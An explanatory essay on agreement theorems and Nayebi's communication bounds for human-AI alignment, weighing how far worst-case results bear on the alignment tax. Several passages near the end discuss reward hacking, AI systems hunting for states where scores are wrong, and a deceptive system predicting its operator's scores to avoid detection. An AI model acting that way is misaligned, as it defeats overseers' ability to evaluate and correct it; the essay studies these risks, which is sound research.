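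3. Alice says 1/2 again. If the prize were in box 3, she would now say 0, so Bob learns that it is in box 1 or box 2.
4. Bob changes his estimate to 1/2, and they agree.

With more boxes, such a conversation might take absurdly long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), writes that he expected this to explain why honest, rational people disagree, but he proved nearly the opposite. Two people with a common prior need only about

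1/(δε²)

messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, whether there are four possible states of the world or 10^30. A message can be as simple as "higher", "lower" or "about the same".

The limit on the number of messages doesn't depend on the number of states, because every message that reveals a disagreement changes someone's estimate. While the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square of the estimates by at least δε². That average can't exceed 1 because the estimates are probabilities, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

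The two people may agree with each other and both be wrong. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that they share a prior. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks the chance is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to rise to 90% on average once he hears hers, but real conversations rarely go that way.

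### When the starting beliefs differ

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) dropped the assumption that an AI system starts with the same prior as every person it works with, because there is no reason to think it does. The final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference.

In this model, N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives, such as honesty, privacy and harmlessness. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of the D possible states of a task. A state might include a user's request and everything the AI system has done so far. The agents succeed if, with probability at least 1 − δ, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other for every objective. With ε = 0.05, a person who expects an action to score 0.80 for privacy counts as agreeing with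 an AI system that expects 0.77.

Nayebi proves four main bounds, shown here without constant factors. The prior distance ν measures how much the agents' starting probabilities differ.

| Agents' computing | Bound | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | Nayebi's own method |
| Unlimited | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits | Every method, in the hardest cases |
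| Unlimited | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | Methods that change beliefs gradually and first reach a common prior |
| Limited | At least e^D samples | Methods that prepare by random sampling, when one state is extremely rare |

D, the number of states a task has, is usually the largest number in these formulas. A task described by 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. For one objective, a person and an AI system exchanging a billion messages a second would need about 40 trillion years. With 20 features, they would need about a thousandth of a second.

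Faster thinking doesn't help, because the agents lack information. At any moment, each agent can sort the states into groups whose members it can't tell apart, as Bob does with the first three boxes. A message might split only one of these groups in two. Nayebi's method continues until the agents' beliefs could all have come from a single prior. Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet proved that this is certain to happen once there are enough groups. In the worst case, each agent has to put every state in its own group. Two agents who each start with all the states in one group then need 14 splits in total for 8 states, and about 2.5 × 10^30 for 2^100 states.

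This count assumes that a disagreement always teaches one of the agents something about the state, which isn't true when their priors differ. Suppose neither agent has any evidence, but one starts with an estimate of 90% and the other with 10%. They can repeat these figures forever without ruling out any state. An AI system could adopt the person's estimate, but the agents in the model don't do this, and the system would have to ask the person every time.

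### What is actually necessary

The first row of the table shows how long one method could take. Only the other three rows give lower bounds on what is required, and the one that applies to every method doesn't depend on D.

To prove that bound, Nayebi gives each agent a private number and makes the objective depend on the sum. An agent that hears only a few bits about another's number can't estimate the sum well. It needs at least six bits to keep its error to 0.01 or less with 90% reliability. A person and an AI system with 1,000 unrelated objectives would therefore have to exchange about 6,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. A million objectives would take less than a megabyte.

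The factor N² is doubtful. The proof adds up the bits needed by every pair of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. In the example with the sum, 100 agents arranged in a line could pass a running total to the far end and then pass the result back. That takes 198 messages, although there are 4,950 pairs. The example supports communication that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, much more slowly than N².

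D appears in the third row, but that row covers only methods that meet two conditions. They must bring the agents to a common prior before settling the objective, and each bit must change the relative odds of any two states by no more than a fixed factor, such as 3. Nayebi considers the second condition realistic because people and AI systems usually change their beliefs gradually. But that condition excludes many ordinary messages. For example, a reliable "yes, this file is private" rules out half of the 2^100 states, and 100 such answers identify the state exactly.

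No method that meets both conditions can do better than the bound, however much computing it has. The bound is lower if the agents start with similar beliefs. Nayebi suggests that a model trained mostly on human writing may have a prior close to people's. With 10^30 states, however, Dν is 10^21 even if the prior distance is only one in a billion.

### Agents with limited computing

No real agent can store 10^30 probabilities, so Aaronson also considers agents that can only score a state and draw random samples of states. Before the conversation, each agent prepares a tree of samples with one level per message and B branches at each point. It uses this tree to estimate what a perfect reasoner would say. For R messages, the tree needs about B^R samples.

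The agents also add a little random noise to their messages. Suppose an agent should say "high" whenever its estimate is above 0.6, and a perfect reasoner's estimate would be 0.6001. A tiny sampling error could reverse the message. With noise, the same error only slightly changes the chance that the agent says "high".

With a common prior, the amount of computation this takes still doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the exponent is about a billion. Aaronson concedes that the procedure isn't practical.

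If the agents don't share a prior, Nayebi's tree also needs about N²D levels to find a common one. With two agents and ε = 0.1, B has to be at least 400. Four yes-or-no features give 16 states, so N²D is 64 and the tree needs about 400^64 samples, or 10^166, which is more than the number of operations the universe can have performed. A person could settle the matter in a few minutes by writing down a probability and a score for each of the 16 states. The number of samples is so large because the method makes agents with limited computing imitate perfect reasoners, so it is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

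An example in both versions of the paper shows how loose such figures are. For two agents with a common prior who need to agree only within 0.5, half the time, the number of steps has about 26 billion digits in the 2025 version and about 19 trillion digits in the 2026 version, which uses larger constants in the proof.

Other methods may avoid much of this. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), agents can reach agreement in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on how many separate quantities their beliefs cover. Nayebi's comparison lists it as working for agents with limited computing and no common prior, but for only one objective at a time. The result doesn't contradict the bound that applies to every method, because that bound doesn't depend on D.

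The last row of the table does give a lower bound for limited agents. If their priors differ only about a rare state, they need enough samples to encounter it, so a state with a probability of one in a million takes about a million samples, much as in ordinary testing. Nayebi gets the exponential figure by setting the state's probability at about e^(−D). A state that rare hardly affects average scores, so the bound matters only if the state is important out of proportion to its probability, or if something makes it more common. An attacker might do that, or an AI system looking for ways to raise its score.

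Nayebi also uses the noise as a simple stand-in for agents that hide their intentions. This makes the model a little more realistic, but a deceptive AI would choose its misleading statements carefully rather than at random.

### Few objectives, and selected states

In talks about the paper, Nayebi concludes that aligning AI systems to "all human values" is intractable, so developers should choose a small set of objectives. Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, is inevitable when there are many states and limited computing, so developers should concentrate on the states that matter most for safety.

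The case for few objectives is strongest when the objectives are unrelated. Nayebi's extreme example has a separate objective for every state. With 10^30 states, even six bits per objective would be infeasible. But no person has 10^30 unrelated opinions, because a brain couldn't store them. If a million judgments about privacy follow from 20 principles, an AI system that understands the principles doesn't have to learn each judgment separately.

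People still care about the objectives left off a short list. An AI system that agrees with its operator about three objectives may sacrifice anything those three don't mention, as a machine built only to make diamonds would. A short list is much safer if it lets people correct the omissions later. Nayebi recommends corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction, doesn't manipulate the people correcting it, and passes the same property on to any systems it creates. In follow-up work, he gives such safety objectives strict priority over the system's task. These objectives have to be simple tests that many actions pass equally well. If every action scored even slightly differently on the top objective, the system would choose by that score alone and never consider its task.

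Concentrating on selected states can greatly reduce the work. If only 20 of the 100 features matter for safety, there are about a million combinations to cover instead of 10^30. But somebody has to choose the right 20, and an unforeseen danger may depend on one of the other 80. The advice is still sensible for known hazards, such as an AI system that can delete backups or send money. Nayebi also recommends repeated checks over limited periods, which are feasible even though no external filter can be right about every possible agent forever.

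The word "inevitable" goes too far. The sampling bound shows that developers can't examine every rare state, and so can't rule out reward hacking by sampling alone. It doesn't show that a system will misbehave in the states they miss, because its behavior there depends on what it learned from the states they did examine.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case bound describes the difficulty of a problem's hardest examples, which can be very different from its typical-case hardness, the difficulty of the examples people usually meet. For example, the simplest version of quicksort, a common way of sorting a list, takes about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but about 500 billion in the worst case.

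Nayebi's lower bounds are worst-case results, which show that agreement is inefficient for some objectives and priors. His operating principle is that people should avoid in practice whatever is inefficient even for ideal agents. This would follow if real tasks were at least as hard as the ones in the proofs. But the proofs combine ideal agents with worst-case tasks, and real tasks may be much easier.

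The problem becomes much easier if the 100 features are independent and each adds a fixed amount to the score or subtracts it. Each agent's beliefs are then 100 probabilities, and the objective is 100 amounts. A person could send all 200 numbers in 1,400 bits, at seven bits each. There are still 10^30 states, but nobody has to go through them. Nayebi mentions independent features as a case in which sampling is easy, but adds that real problems are unlikely to be so simple.

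Worst cases can be common. The simplest version of quicksort is slowest on a list that is already in order, and such lists are very common. An AI system that searches for the highest score may also find exactly the states in which the score is wrong. Worst cases therefore matter more for alignment than for most computing problems, though we can't use a worst-case theorem to work out how often a particular system will reach them.

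### What the bounds leave out

In these proofs, the states are mostly labels, and learning about one may tell you nothing about the next. Trained networks generalise. For example, training Claude models to give ethical advice improved their own behaviour. If learning one principle can change behaviour in a billion situations, the number of situations is a poor measure of the effort alignment takes. Such generalisation is unreliable, as Lindsey's remarks about alignment training show, but whether it works depends on the network and its training, which the proofs don't model.

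A lower bound on everything the agents must communicate is not a lower bound on the alignment tax, because the tax counts only what an aligned system needs beyond the unaligned baseline. The information has to come from somewhere, but developers already train models on trillions of words to make them capable, and those words contain a great deal about what people value. If alignment training only has to direct the model to use that knowledge, the extra information could be small.

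The model also measures agreement, which is different from alignment in Christiano's sense. The assistant that mistakenly bought apples was aligned but didn't agree with its operator. A deceptive system might predict every score its operator would give and use those predictions to avoid getting caught, so even a complete solution to the agreement problem would not show that the system was trying to do what its operator wanted.

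For trained systems, the results rule out a checker that is right about every program, and show that each unrelated objective requires at least a few bits of communication. Neither result implies a large alignment tax. A more informative bound would have to be based on the objectives people actually have and on how networks generalise, and nobody has proved one.
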